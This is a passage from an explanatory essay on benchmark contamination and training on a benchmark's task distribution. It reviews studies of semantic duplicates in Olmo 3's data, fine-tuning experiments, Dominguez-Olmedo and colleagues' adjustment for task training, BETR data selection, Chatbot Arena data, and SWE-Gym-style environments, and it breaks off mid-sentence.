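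This may be why researchers disagree about how to classify semantic duplicates. Angulo and colleagues classify rephrased test items as direct contamination, but they list the work of Spiesberger and colleagues under a separate "distributional" type, in which the model has learned the pattern of the items.

### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

A real training corpus is too large for anyone to carefully compare every text with every test item, so Spiesberger and colleagues first narrowed the search for semantic duplicates with embeddings. They embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data that the Allen Institute used to turn the base model into Olmo 3 Instruct, an instruction-following model. They then ranked the texts by cosine similarity to each test item. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two embeddings match, and it equals 1 when the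 directions are identical.

For each item, they took either the closest 100 or a random 100 of the most similar 0.1% of texts. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then classified each pair of item and text as, for instance, equivalent, more general, simpler or unrelated. Similarity alone would not have identified duplicates reliably. Almost no pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, but even above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were.

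The main search covered MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks for beginners, and CodeForces, a benchmark of programming contest problems. Every MBPP item and 76% of CodeForces items had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches. The single closest match was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP items and 28% of CodeForces items. Easier contest problems were more likely to have duplicates. The sample left out most of the pretraining data, so a complete search would probably find more duplicates.

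The 76% figure doesn't mean that three quarters of CodeForces leaked. A breakdown of the confirmed pairs shows how different the duplicates were from copies:

| Form of duplicate | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Another natural language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
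| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 63.2% | 42.9% |

The largest group is also the most debatable. The judge's instructions for the final check were to accept a pair if the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem. This standard is looser than the definition, because such insight may not be enough to solve the whole problem.

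In one example pair from the study's appendix, the test item concerns divisibility in an ordering of the numbers from 1 to n, with n up to 500,000. It is the "hard version" of a contest problem, and only the large n makes it hard. The training problem allows any list of numbers, so the judge classified it as more general. But its lists have at most 100,000 entries, and a program fast enough for those may be too slow for the test item.

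The judge also missed duplicates. The researchers classified some CodeForces pairs by hand and ran the judge on them repeatedly. It rejected 30.4% of the pairs in which the training problem covered the test problem, and wrongly accepted only 4.3% of those in which the training problem was simpler. So the count is probably too low by the researchers' own standard, though someone with a stricter standard would still get a lower count.

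The filters that developers describe are not designed to find reworded or equivalent test items. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed the decontamination methods that seven developers have disclosed and found that every method described in any detail compares strings of text. Google mentions a semantic filter for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't explain it.

The researchers also found that the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles that the Allen Institute had used to evaluate the model. For grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. ZebraLogic accuracy had risen from 28.4% to 32.9% during the reinforcement learning stage, which the researchers attributed to the copies. That explanation is likely but not certain, because accuracy had risen more than twice as much,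 from 18% to 28.4%, in the previous stage, whose data contained no copies.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To fill the gap that Yang and colleagues had left, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in two. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or duplicates of one half, then tested it on both halves and on a control benchmark. Memorized answers, as with Model A, should raise scores only on the "seen" half. Shallow generalization, as with Model B, should raise scores on both the "seen" and "unseen" halves but not on the control.

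The researchers used MuSR, ZebraLogic and MBPP. The MuSR items are long murder mysteries that a program generates from a tree of facts about two suspects. To make duplicates, the researchers kept the solution and generated a new story, either from the same tree or from one with some branches changed. In the most altered version, they replaced all the facts about the innocent suspect. For ZebraLogic, they shuffled the clues, swapped categories (for example, colours for shapes) and paraphrased the text. For MBPP, they paraphrased the tasks and had a model write different Python solutions, which they checked against the benchmark's tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning that Olmo was trained on.

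The table gives the main results as percentages of correct answers. The control for MuSR was True Detective, another set of mysteries. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC Challenge, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Most altered duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
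| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Shuffled, swapped and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

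The clearest result is on MuSR, where accuracy rose by more than 20 percentage points. It made no difference whether the model had trained on the test item itself, a rewritten version of it, or only other mysteries, so the model evidently hadn't memorized the culprits. It could have learned a routine for checking each suspect, since all the mysteries come from one generator and are solved by considering means, motive and opportunity.

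The quality of the worked reasoning also mattered. In another set of runs, the student's accuracy was about 86% or 87% with Opus 4.5 as teacher and about 82% with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The teachers themselves scored 91.6% and 84.0% on MuSR. The student came close to its teacher in both cases, which suggests that it was learning the teacher's way of solving these mysteries.

On ZebraLogic, only exact copies helped. Paraphrases had little effect, and the most heavily altered puzzles reduced accuracy by almost 9 points. The researchers suspect that the alterations made both the puzzles and the worked reasoning too different from the originals. The "unseen" label is also unreliable here, because about half of the benchmark was already in the model's reinforcement learning data.

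On MBPP, training on exact copies raised scores by 16.6 points on the seen half and only 2.4 on the unseen half, which looks like memorization. Training on duplicates raised scores by 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. Each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain could partly be chance.

### Duplicates at a natural rate

Because fine-tuning only on duplicates is unrealistic, Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a proportion based on the duplicates they had found in real data. About 40% of the sampled texts among the 0.1% most similar to an MBPP item were duplicates of it. That gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 duplicates of a given item per 10,000 training examples.

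They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of the 125 items in the seen half. They chose MuSR because they had found no duplicates of it in Olmo's data, so the only ones in the fine-tuning set were those they had added. A second version contained 500 exact copies instead, and a clean version contained neither. They trained three base models on each version for ten epochs, or passes through the data. After ten epochs, the scores were as follows:

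| Model | Half | Clean | Duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Compared with clean training, training on duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The Olmo result is the weakest because there was no gain on unseen items after five epochs, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 50% and 56% on a task with two suspects, which is little better than guessing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to attempt this kind of task at all.

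The "natural" rate also needs some qualification because it comes from MBPP, whose items are programming exercises that textbooks and websites often repeat. If the rate holds for each of the 257 MBPP items used in the search, and no training text duplicates more than one of them, then a tenth of the training data duplicates MBPP items. That seems too high for a general corpus, so either many texts duplicate several items or the estimate is too high. The MuSR runs are best understood as an estimate of what happens to a benchmark whose items are as common as MBPP's. The model also encountered duplicates of each seen item 40 times in total over the ten epochs.

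Naturally occurring duplicates are also messier than the artificial ones. The C function for the volume of a sphere computes 4/3 with integer division, which gives 1, so its result is too small. The solution attached to the general cake problem returns 4 triangles instead of 2 for an eight-sided cake with corners 1, 2, 5 and 6 chosen and no others allowed. A model that learns from such examples may gain less than one that learns from Opus 4.5's examples.

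### How far the gains carried over

The evidence that training on duplicates improves performance on unseen items from the same benchmark is fairly strong, at least for MuSR. The claim that the gains are limited to the same benchmark is much less certain, because it depends on the control benchmarks.

Olmo 3 scores near chance on True Detective, the control for MuSR. A model that is mostly guessing could become somewhat better at solving mysteries without its score rising. Spiesberger and colleagues recognize this and recommend controls on which the model scores well above chance. Qwen3 improved modestly on True Detective after they trained it on MuSR duplicates, which is some evidence against a purely shallow gain.

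The control for ZebraLogic is ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions. Getting much better at logic puzzles would not teach someone science, so a flat score on ARC Challenge is expected whether or not the gain on ZebraLogic was shallow. A different set of logic puzzles would have been a better control.

MBPP has the most suitable control, HumanEval, and the gain did carry over to it. Training on duplicates of MBPP items raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself. Exact copies didn't have this effect. The duplicates included several different solutions to each task, with comments explaining each line of code, so they may have given the model varied training in basic Python. Alternatively, HumanEval and MBPP may be so alike that both belong to one distribution of short Python exercises, in which case HumanEval is too close to MBPP to test wider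 skill. Either way, the result doesn't fit the pattern stated in the paper's title.

The runs on similar texts that were not duplicates test whether material on the same topic is enough to raise a score. MuSR rose by 2.6 points and MBPP by 2.4, both within the margin of error, and ZebraLogic fell by 14. Taken at face value, these results mean that similarity of topic alone does not raise scores. A corpus full of Python code or detective stories is therefore not evidence that a model's score on MBPP or MuSR is inflated.

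There are two reasons to be cautious about this. For MuSR, the closest texts in the corpus had a cosine similarity of only about 0.40, so the texts counted as similar weren't very similar. These texts also came from Olmo's own training data, so the model had already learned from them once and may have had little left to gain. The fall on ZebraLogic fits this explanation, since more training on data from the first fine-tuning stage moved the model's score from 36.9% back towards the 18% it had after that stage.

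Still, the contrast with the unseen halves is large. A new murder mystery from MuSR's generator has different suspects, clues and culprit from the one in the test, so it is not a semantic duplicate. Yet practice on such mysteries, with good worked reasoning, raised scores by about 20 points. Removing all semantic duplicates of test items would still allow that kind of practice.

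## Training on the same kind of task as the benchmark

Training a model on new MuSR mysteries is an example of distributional teaching to the test. The training tasks follow the benchmark's distribution, at least approximately, but the developer chooses them independently of the test items, so knowing the test items would not help anyone guess which tasks are in the training data.

Training problems chosen independently of the test can still match some test items by chance. In the invented benchmark with 400,000 possible word problems, a developer who draws 10,000 at random should expect to include 10,000 × 200 / 400,000 = 5 of the 200 test items. Decontamination would remove those 5 and leave the other 9,995. The 5 leaked answers could add at most 2.5 percentage points to the score, while practice on the 40 types raised Model B's score by 30 points.

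### The forms it takes

The most direct way to train on the same kind of task as a benchmark is to use the benchmark's own training split. OLMo 2's developers did this with GSM8K, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that many influential instruction datasets contain such splits or derive from them. Developers can also pretrain on text in a test's format, as StableLM 2's developers did with their rewritten text.

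A developer without enough real tasks can generate synthetic ones. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a small sample of the prompts people send to a leaderboard is enough to produce synthetic data close to the original distribution. Developers also build reinforcement learning environments modeled on benchmarks.

Developers can also select pretraining documents because they resemble a benchmark. *OPUS* (2026) scores each document by its highest cosine similarity to any item in the benchmark's validation set. It uses these scores to build a small proxy set that matches the benchmark's distribution, then uses the proxy set to guide the choice of training data at every step.

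Only some of these practices fit the definition exactly. A training split usually comes from the same distribution as the test, but a web page selected because it resembles a test question may share only the topic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the broader term "training on the test task" for any practice that uses knowledge about evaluation tasks during training. Most of the evidence concerns this broader category.

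A developer can train on the same kind of task as a benchmark without intending to. Suppose a team tries several filters for web text and keeps the one that gives the best benchmark scores. The team is choosing text that suits those benchmarks, though it may think it is just looking for good text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used filter, came about in roughly this way. Its creators tried different sets of "high-quality" examples, tested the resulting models on benchmarks, and settled on instruction data and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

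### Same distribution, very different gains

How much can a model gain from practice on the same distribution? Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned open models on a general instruction dataset mixed with benchmark items. They distinguish three levels of contamination. In exact contamination, the added data are copies of test items. In semantic-level contamination, they are paraphrases of test items. In domain-level contamination, the added data D_con follow the same distribution as the test,

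D_con ∼ P_test,

as they do when someone splits a benchmark at random, trains on one part and tests on the other.

The table gives the share of correct answers for Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, when each added item appeared three times in training. The clean model trained on the same number of examples without any benchmark items. Its score differs between rows because each level has its own test set.

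| Level | TruthfulQA, clean | TruthfulQA, contaminated | MMLU, clean | MMLU, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Semantic | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Domain | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

Training on copies or paraphrases of test items raised scores on both benchmarks, but training on other items from the same benchmark raised scores by 59 points on TruthfulQA and only 7 on MMLU. This is probably because TruthfulQA is much more uniform. Its questions test whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a model can learn what the right answers tend to look like. MMLU covers many academic and professional subjects, and training on law questions does little to help a model answer chemistry questions.

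So we can infer little about how far a score rose from knowing that the developer trained on the benchmark's distribution. A 59-point gain on TruthfulQA from a small dataset is also hard to interpret as a general improvement in truthfulness, since the model probably learned how the benchmark works.

### Newer models against older ones

Chai and colleagues knew what they had added to the training data, but for most published models, nobody outside the company knows what the training data contains. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore looked for the effect of task training in the scores of 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They split the models into those released before and after November 2023, because technical reports began to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining around then.

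A fair comparison has to account for the computation used to train each model, which the researchers estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this formula, training Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and training Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens took about 8.4 × 10²³. The two models have similar scores despite their very different sizes.

They then fitted this equation to the scores on each benchmark:

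A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε.

A is accuracy and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy doesn't change with compute below the threshold cₑ, and above it rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the rate α. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, and ε is noise. θ is therefore the average advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

The advantage was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. (In a July 2024 preprint covering 53 models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had put the GSM8K figure at 17 points.) These large differences have at least two possible explanations. Developers may have found better ways to train models, or they may have given the newer models more practice on the kinds of task in the benchmarks.

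To decide between these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark before testing it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training splits of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematical problems from two public datasets. They trained each model for three passes over the data.

Older models improved a great deal, and some that had scored no better than random guessing made double-digit gains, while newer models improved little. After the adjustment, the difference between the two groups was about half a point on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. The researchers conclude that newer models had scored higher mainly because they had already received this kind of training.

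They ran the same test on five more benchmarks, using the models they had already fine-tuned. The last two columns give the size of the remaining gap, in either direction, and whether it was statistically significant.

| Benchmark | Newer models' advantage, in points | Gap after equal practice | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 | No |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 | No |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 | No |
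| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 | No |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 | No |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 | Yes |
| MATH, hardest level | 1.6 | 1.3 | Yes |

Leaked test questions were an unlikely explanation for newer models' advantage on GPQA and MuSR, because GPQA's creators restrict access to its questions and MuSR was new at the time. The advantage disappeared after the models were trained on other multiple-choice questions. This evidence is limited because the initial gaps were small and the base models got few GPQA questions right.

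The adjustment worked less well on MMLU Pro. Its questions have ten answer options, but most of the practice questions had four, so the models had little practice choosing letters after D. When the researchers randomly removed six wrong options from every question, equal practice reduced the advantage from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant.

The adjustment also changed the models' MMLU rankings, by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16. Before the adjustment, the Pythia models, which were trained on a collection with little task data, did no better than guessing, while Qwen 1.5, whose developers had included instruction data in pretraining, appeared clearly better. Afterwards, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed much the same trend. A low score can therefore also be misleading if the model has not been trained on the test's format.

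### Reproducing the gap

If task training explains the advantage of newer models, training older models on the task should create the same advantage. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the larger of the older models on the practice data, this time for a single pass. The copies outperformed the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' advantage. Further fine-tuning of both groups reduced the gap to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

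They also trained a classifier to guess whether a model was old or new from its compute and accuracy. It was right 64.6% of the time using MMLU scores and 73.9% using GSM8K scores. When the older models had been fine-tuned on 64,000 practice examples, it was right only about 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The classifier could then barely distinguish older models from newer ones by compute and accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the models are alike in other ways.

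### The same questions in another format

Another experiment helps distinguish the effect of practice from that of memorized test items. In the usual MMLU format, the prompt lists four options and the model picks a letter. In a cloze evaluation, the prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. The questions and correct answers are the same in both formats.

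ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use the cloze format, in which newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers turned the same questions into lettered multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning all the models on the MMLU practice data removed most of that lead. Switching MMLU itself from lettered options to the cloze format cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8.

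If newer models had simply memorized more answers, we would expect them to do better in the cloze format too. They didn't, which suggests they had become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing much more about the subjects. This argument is weaker for MMLU, because leaked copies of its questions probably kept the lettered format, and a model might remember that the answer to a question is C without being able to produce the answer itself. Memorized letters are a less convincing explanation for HellaSwag, because the researchers had to create the lettered version.

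None of this applies directly to GSM8K, where the model has to work out a numerical answer. We therefore know least about what the practice taught models for GSM8K, the benchmark with the largest advantage in the study. It could have taught them the format, routines for particular types of word problem, or mathematics that is useful elsewhere.

### Could equal practice hide a real difference?

Fine-tuning removed the advantage of newer models, but it did not bring all models to the same level. Models with more compute still scored much higher after the adjustment. Compute and the other terms in the equation explained 98.9% of the variation in MMLU scores and 95.8% in GSM8K scores.

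The adjustment may hide differences in wider skill, and this possibility is harder to rule out. Suppose that practice on the invented benchmark's 40 types raises any model's score on those types to 70% but no higher. After equal practice, Model C, which is good at word problems in general, ties with Model B and with a model that had no earlier preparation. On new types, C still solves 70% and the other two solve 40%. The adjusted benchmark scores would hide C's advantage because practice can substitute for skill on that benchmark. If practice added to skill instead, C would score higher after equal practice, and the adjustment would reveal its advantage.

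Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state their causal assumptions in an appendix. The date of a model (N) influences its compute (C) and the amount of training on the test task (T). Compute may also influence task training, since a larger dataset may contain more of it. All three influence accuracy:

A = f(C) + ψN + γT + η + ε.

Here f(C) is the effect of compute, η is a constant, ψ is the direct effect of being newer, and γ is the effect of task training. T can't be observed, but the researchers assume that enough fine-tuning sets it to the same value for every model. γT is then constant, and any remaining advantage of newer models is an estimate of ψ.

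The estimate was −0.4 points for MMLU, with a standard error of 0.9, and 0.0 for GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2. The effect through task training was 7.1 points for MMLU and 16.8 for GSM8K. The estimate for MMLU is fairly precise. For GSM8K, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +6 points, so newer models could have an advantage of several points that the study did not detect.

Three assumptions matter most here.

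- Task training has to saturate, so that a model with a lot of earlier practice and one with none end up equally prepared. The researchers' evidence is that older models caught up, but this is also the result they are trying to explain.
- Fine-tuning after pretraining has to have roughly the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining. The comparison between newer models and fine-tuned older ones gives this some support.
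- The effects have to add up. The equation has no term for practice helping some kinds of model more than others, so it excludes the situation in which Model C ties with weaker models.

Fine-tuning may also have suited older models better. Among the newer models, Qwen 2, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and two Olmo models lost accuracy at the standard learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. The researchers used a lower rate for them. As a check, they chose the best of five rates for every newer model on MMLU and left the older models at their original rates. The newer models went from 0.5 points behind to 0.5 points ahead, so the learning rate doesn't explain the MMLU result.

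Moving the cutoff between older and newer models to September 2023 or January 2024 gave similar results. So did grouping the models by language, with those trained on both English and Chinese in one group and those trained mainly on English in the other. The bilingual models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K, and giving all the models the same amount of training on the kind of task being tested again removed the difference.

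The study gives strong evidence that training on the same kind of task could explain why newer models do better on MMLU, and the format experiment makes this explanation likely. The evidence for GSM8K is weaker. Neither result rules out that the newer models were also better outside the benchmarks, and the study covers only models from 2024 or earlier.

The adjustment requires a lot of computation, access to each model's parameters, and enough suitable practice data. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on H100 processors. In their preprint, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concede that it would be hard to correct for a developer's own private task data.

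### Choosing pretraining data to match benchmarks

Researchers at Apple tested what happens when a developer deliberately selects web text for its likeness to benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes their method, called BETR, short for benchmark-targeted ranking. It works in three steps:

1. The researchers compute embeddings of examples from benchmark training splits and of 10 million web documents.
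2. Each benchmark example ranks all of these documents by similarity, and a document's score is the best rank it gets from any example.
3. A small classifier learns to recognize the top 10% of documents. The researchers use it to filter the full collection, which is far too large to compare directly, and keep the best-scoring 10% of tokens.

The target was a group of ten common benchmarks called Core, which includes MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag. Over a range of model sizes, BETR needed 1.8 to 2.5 times less compute than training on DCLM-Baseline data to reach the same Core accuracy, and 4.7 times less than training on unfiltered data.

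Leaked test items do not explain this. Core accuracy was 62.4% when the researchers used test items as the target and 62.3% when they used training items. Removing documents that overlapped with the test sets lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 62.3%. Even the highest-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the closest benchmark example, so most were probably web pages on related subjects rather than reworded test questions.

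To see whether the gains carried over, the researchers tested models on 39 other benchmarks, called Noncore. They also built a version of BETR that targeted Noncore instead of Core. These are the average scores for models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

| Method of selection | Core | Noncore |
|---|---|---|
| BETR, targeting Core | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR, targeting Noncore | 65.0 | 46.4 |
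| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The model with the best Core score came third on Noncore. The researchers call this an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

However, the comparison is not entirely neutral. One of the two better methods targeted the Noncore benchmarks directly, so its higher score on them is unsurprising. The other, DCLM-Baseline, may have had an unintended advantage on them, because its team tuned its filter against benchmarks and the Apple researchers took the Noncore benchmarks from that team's evaluation suite. The results support a trade-off between benchmarks, but they don't show how much targeting Core reduced general ability, because every method in the table may have targeted some benchmarks.

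Targeting a single benchmark had much stronger effects. In smaller training runs, selecting documents to match WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, gave the best score on WinoGrande. It gave only 27.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and targeting MMLU itself gave 53.0%. Gains did carry over to closely related tests, since selecting for the easier ARC questions also improved scores on the harder ones and on MMLU. The version of BETR that targeted 39 varied benchmarks, but not Core, scored slightly higher on Core than DCLM-Baseline did. Training toward enough different benchmarks may give a model fairly general skill.

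*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares an independent run of BETR with another filter aimed at the same seven benchmarks. With 1.34-billion-parameter models and a single source of web text, BETR averaged 60.63% on the seven targets and the other filter 61.85%. The averages over all eleven benchmarks imply scores of roughly 39.5% and 43.4% on the four that neither filter targeted. The gap between the filters was thus about 1.2 points on the targeted benchmarks and 3.9 on the rest, so the loss of breadth depends on the method as well as the target.

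### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard based on human preferences. A user enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The test set keeps changing because users keep writing new prompts. Developers whose models appear there often can collect many of these prompts, and Singh and colleagues wanted to know how useful the prompts would be for training.

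"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes three fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, each with the same number of examples. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The paper tests the resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B. It also tests them on MMLU, a dissimilar benchmark.

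| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains are "highly specific" and ask whether the model overfit to a narrow distribution.

The large gain on ArenaHard is convincing, but the conclusion about specificity is too strong. MMLU is too different from ArenaHard to be the control, since a model could become much better at answering users' requests without getting more academic questions right. Another test of open-ended conversation, with prompts from people who don't use the Arena, would have shown more clearly whether the model had learned to be helpful or learned what Arena voters and GPT-4o rate highly.

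The training data were not strictly independent of the test either. Of the December 2024 Arena prompts that Singh and colleagues examined, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-duplicates. If 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had close matches in the training data and the model won on every one of them, its win rate would rise about 7 points from the original 23.5%. The observed gain was 26 points, so repeated prompts would explain only part of it. The true overlap could be higher, since ArenaHard's prompts also came from the Arena.

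LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a static benchmark with a language model as judge, so the result does not establish a similar gain in human votes. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings, but a correlation among existing models may weaken once someone trains a model for one of the two tests. LMArena is right that the size of the gain on the live leaderboard remains unknown. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on it.

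### Contamination or preparation?

Chai and colleagues call a model contaminated if its training data include items from the test's distribution, even when none of them match the test items. By that definition, every model trained on MNIST's official training images is contaminated. The label makes more sense given that they want to estimate how a model would have scored with only general training data, since any training on the benchmark's distribution interferes with that estimate.

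Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that such training is not malpractice and compare it to altitude training. The 1968 Olympics took place in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, and runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organizers did not ban the practice afterwards, and athletes came to regard it as a good way to train. The researchers argue that knowledge of a test will always influence training when developers compete, and that nobody can effectively detect or forbid this, so they would rather give every model the same preparation.

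The analogy works well for a competition where only the result matters. An Olympic medal goes to whoever runs fastest on the day. Readers of an MMLU score, however, usually want to infer something more from it. A coach who used times from Mexico City to predict who would win at sea level would need to know which runners had prepared for the altitude.

In the Arena dispute, people again disagree partly because they want the score to mean different things. LMArena's organizers argue that access to Arena data helps developers satisfy the preferences of millions of people. Singh and colleagues want the ranking to reflect general quality, and they propose limiting how many model variants a developer can test privately. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, proposes releasing all the data so every developer can train on it. He thinks training on Arena data is unfair only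 when some developers can do much more of it than others, and that a high Arena score means only that Arena users like the model.

Releasing the data would make the competition fairer, but it wouldn't make the winner's score a better guide to other uses. Even if every developer prepared equally for Arena users, a company choosing a model for legal work would still have to find out how well the models handle that work.

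Whether training on a benchmark's task distribution invalidates a score depends on the claim the score is used to support. A developer that trained on GSM8K's training split can fairly claim that its model solves a certain share of GSM8K-style problems. It can't use the same score to claim that its training method is better than that of a rival that skipped the split, unless both models get the same preparation. To claim that the model has become better at mathematics in general, the developer needs evidence from other tests. It would be false to claim that the model learned to solve GSM8K-style problems without specific practice.

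What the developer discloses also matters. Readers who know that the training data included the benchmark's training split can take that into account when they interpret the score. If the developer presents the score as evidence of general reasoning without mentioning that training, readers have good reason to feel misled, even though no test item leaked.

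## Reinforcement learning environments built on a benchmark's pattern

Many benchmark creators publish their procedure for making items. A developer who wants practice material for a benchmark can run the same procedure on other raw material to build a reinforcement learning environment that has the benchmark's form but contains none of its items.

### Running the benchmark's procedure again

SWE-bench, which includes the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, follows a procedure that is easy to repeat. Each task comes from a real issue (a bug report or request) and its fix in one of 12 popular Python repositories. *SERA* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, explains that the model's patch passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any test that already succeeded.

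Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built a set of training tasks in nearly the same way:

1. They selected 358 active Python repositories and ran SWE-bench's own extraction script on them. This gave 64,689 raw tasks, each with an issue, a snapshot of the code and a set of tests.
2. For 11 of the repositories, they installed the software that each task needs in order to run.
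3. They ran SWE-bench's validation script, which checks that the original programmer's fix passes more tests than the unrepaired code. They kept the 2,438 tasks that met this condition.

To avoid contamination, Pan and colleagues chose 11 repositories for SWE-Gym that are not among SWE-bench's 12. The two sets are otherwise much alike. The average issue is 240 words long in SWE-Gym and 195 in SWE-bench, and the average task has about ten failing tests in SWE-Gym and nine in SWE-bench. But the fixes are longer in SWE-Gym, at 70 edited lines compared with 33.

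Whether SWE-Gym comes from SWE-bench's distribution depends on how we define the population. SWE-Gym is more or less a second sample if the population is all the issues in popular Python projects that SWE-bench's procedure could turn into tasks, but it lies outside the population if we count only issues in SWE-bench's 12 repositories. Most readers of a SWE-bench score care about the wider population, since few of them maintain those 12 projects. Under the wider definition, training on SWE-Gym is distributional teaching to the test.

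The supply of suitable issues limits this procedure. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) avoided the limit by starting with working code and breaking it. Sometimes a language model introduces a mistake into a function or undoes an earlier improvement, and sometimes a program makes a random change, such as deleting a condition. If existing tests then fail, the broken code becomes a task, and a language model writes an issue that describes the bug. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories, roughly 100 tasks for every problem in SWE-bench Verified, and cost about $1,360. *SWE-smith* also excluded SWE-bench's 12 repositories.

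An environment can also copy a benchmark's harness, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions and runs the model's commands. Or it can copy only the verifier. Such copies are openly in demand. Barber and Denain mention that Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. But one founder told them that coding environments were moving beyond SWE-bench Verified's simple tests towards imitations of a programmer's whole working setup.

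### How this differs from training on text

In ordinary fine-tuning, the training data contain the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own. A common method compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt i receives reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

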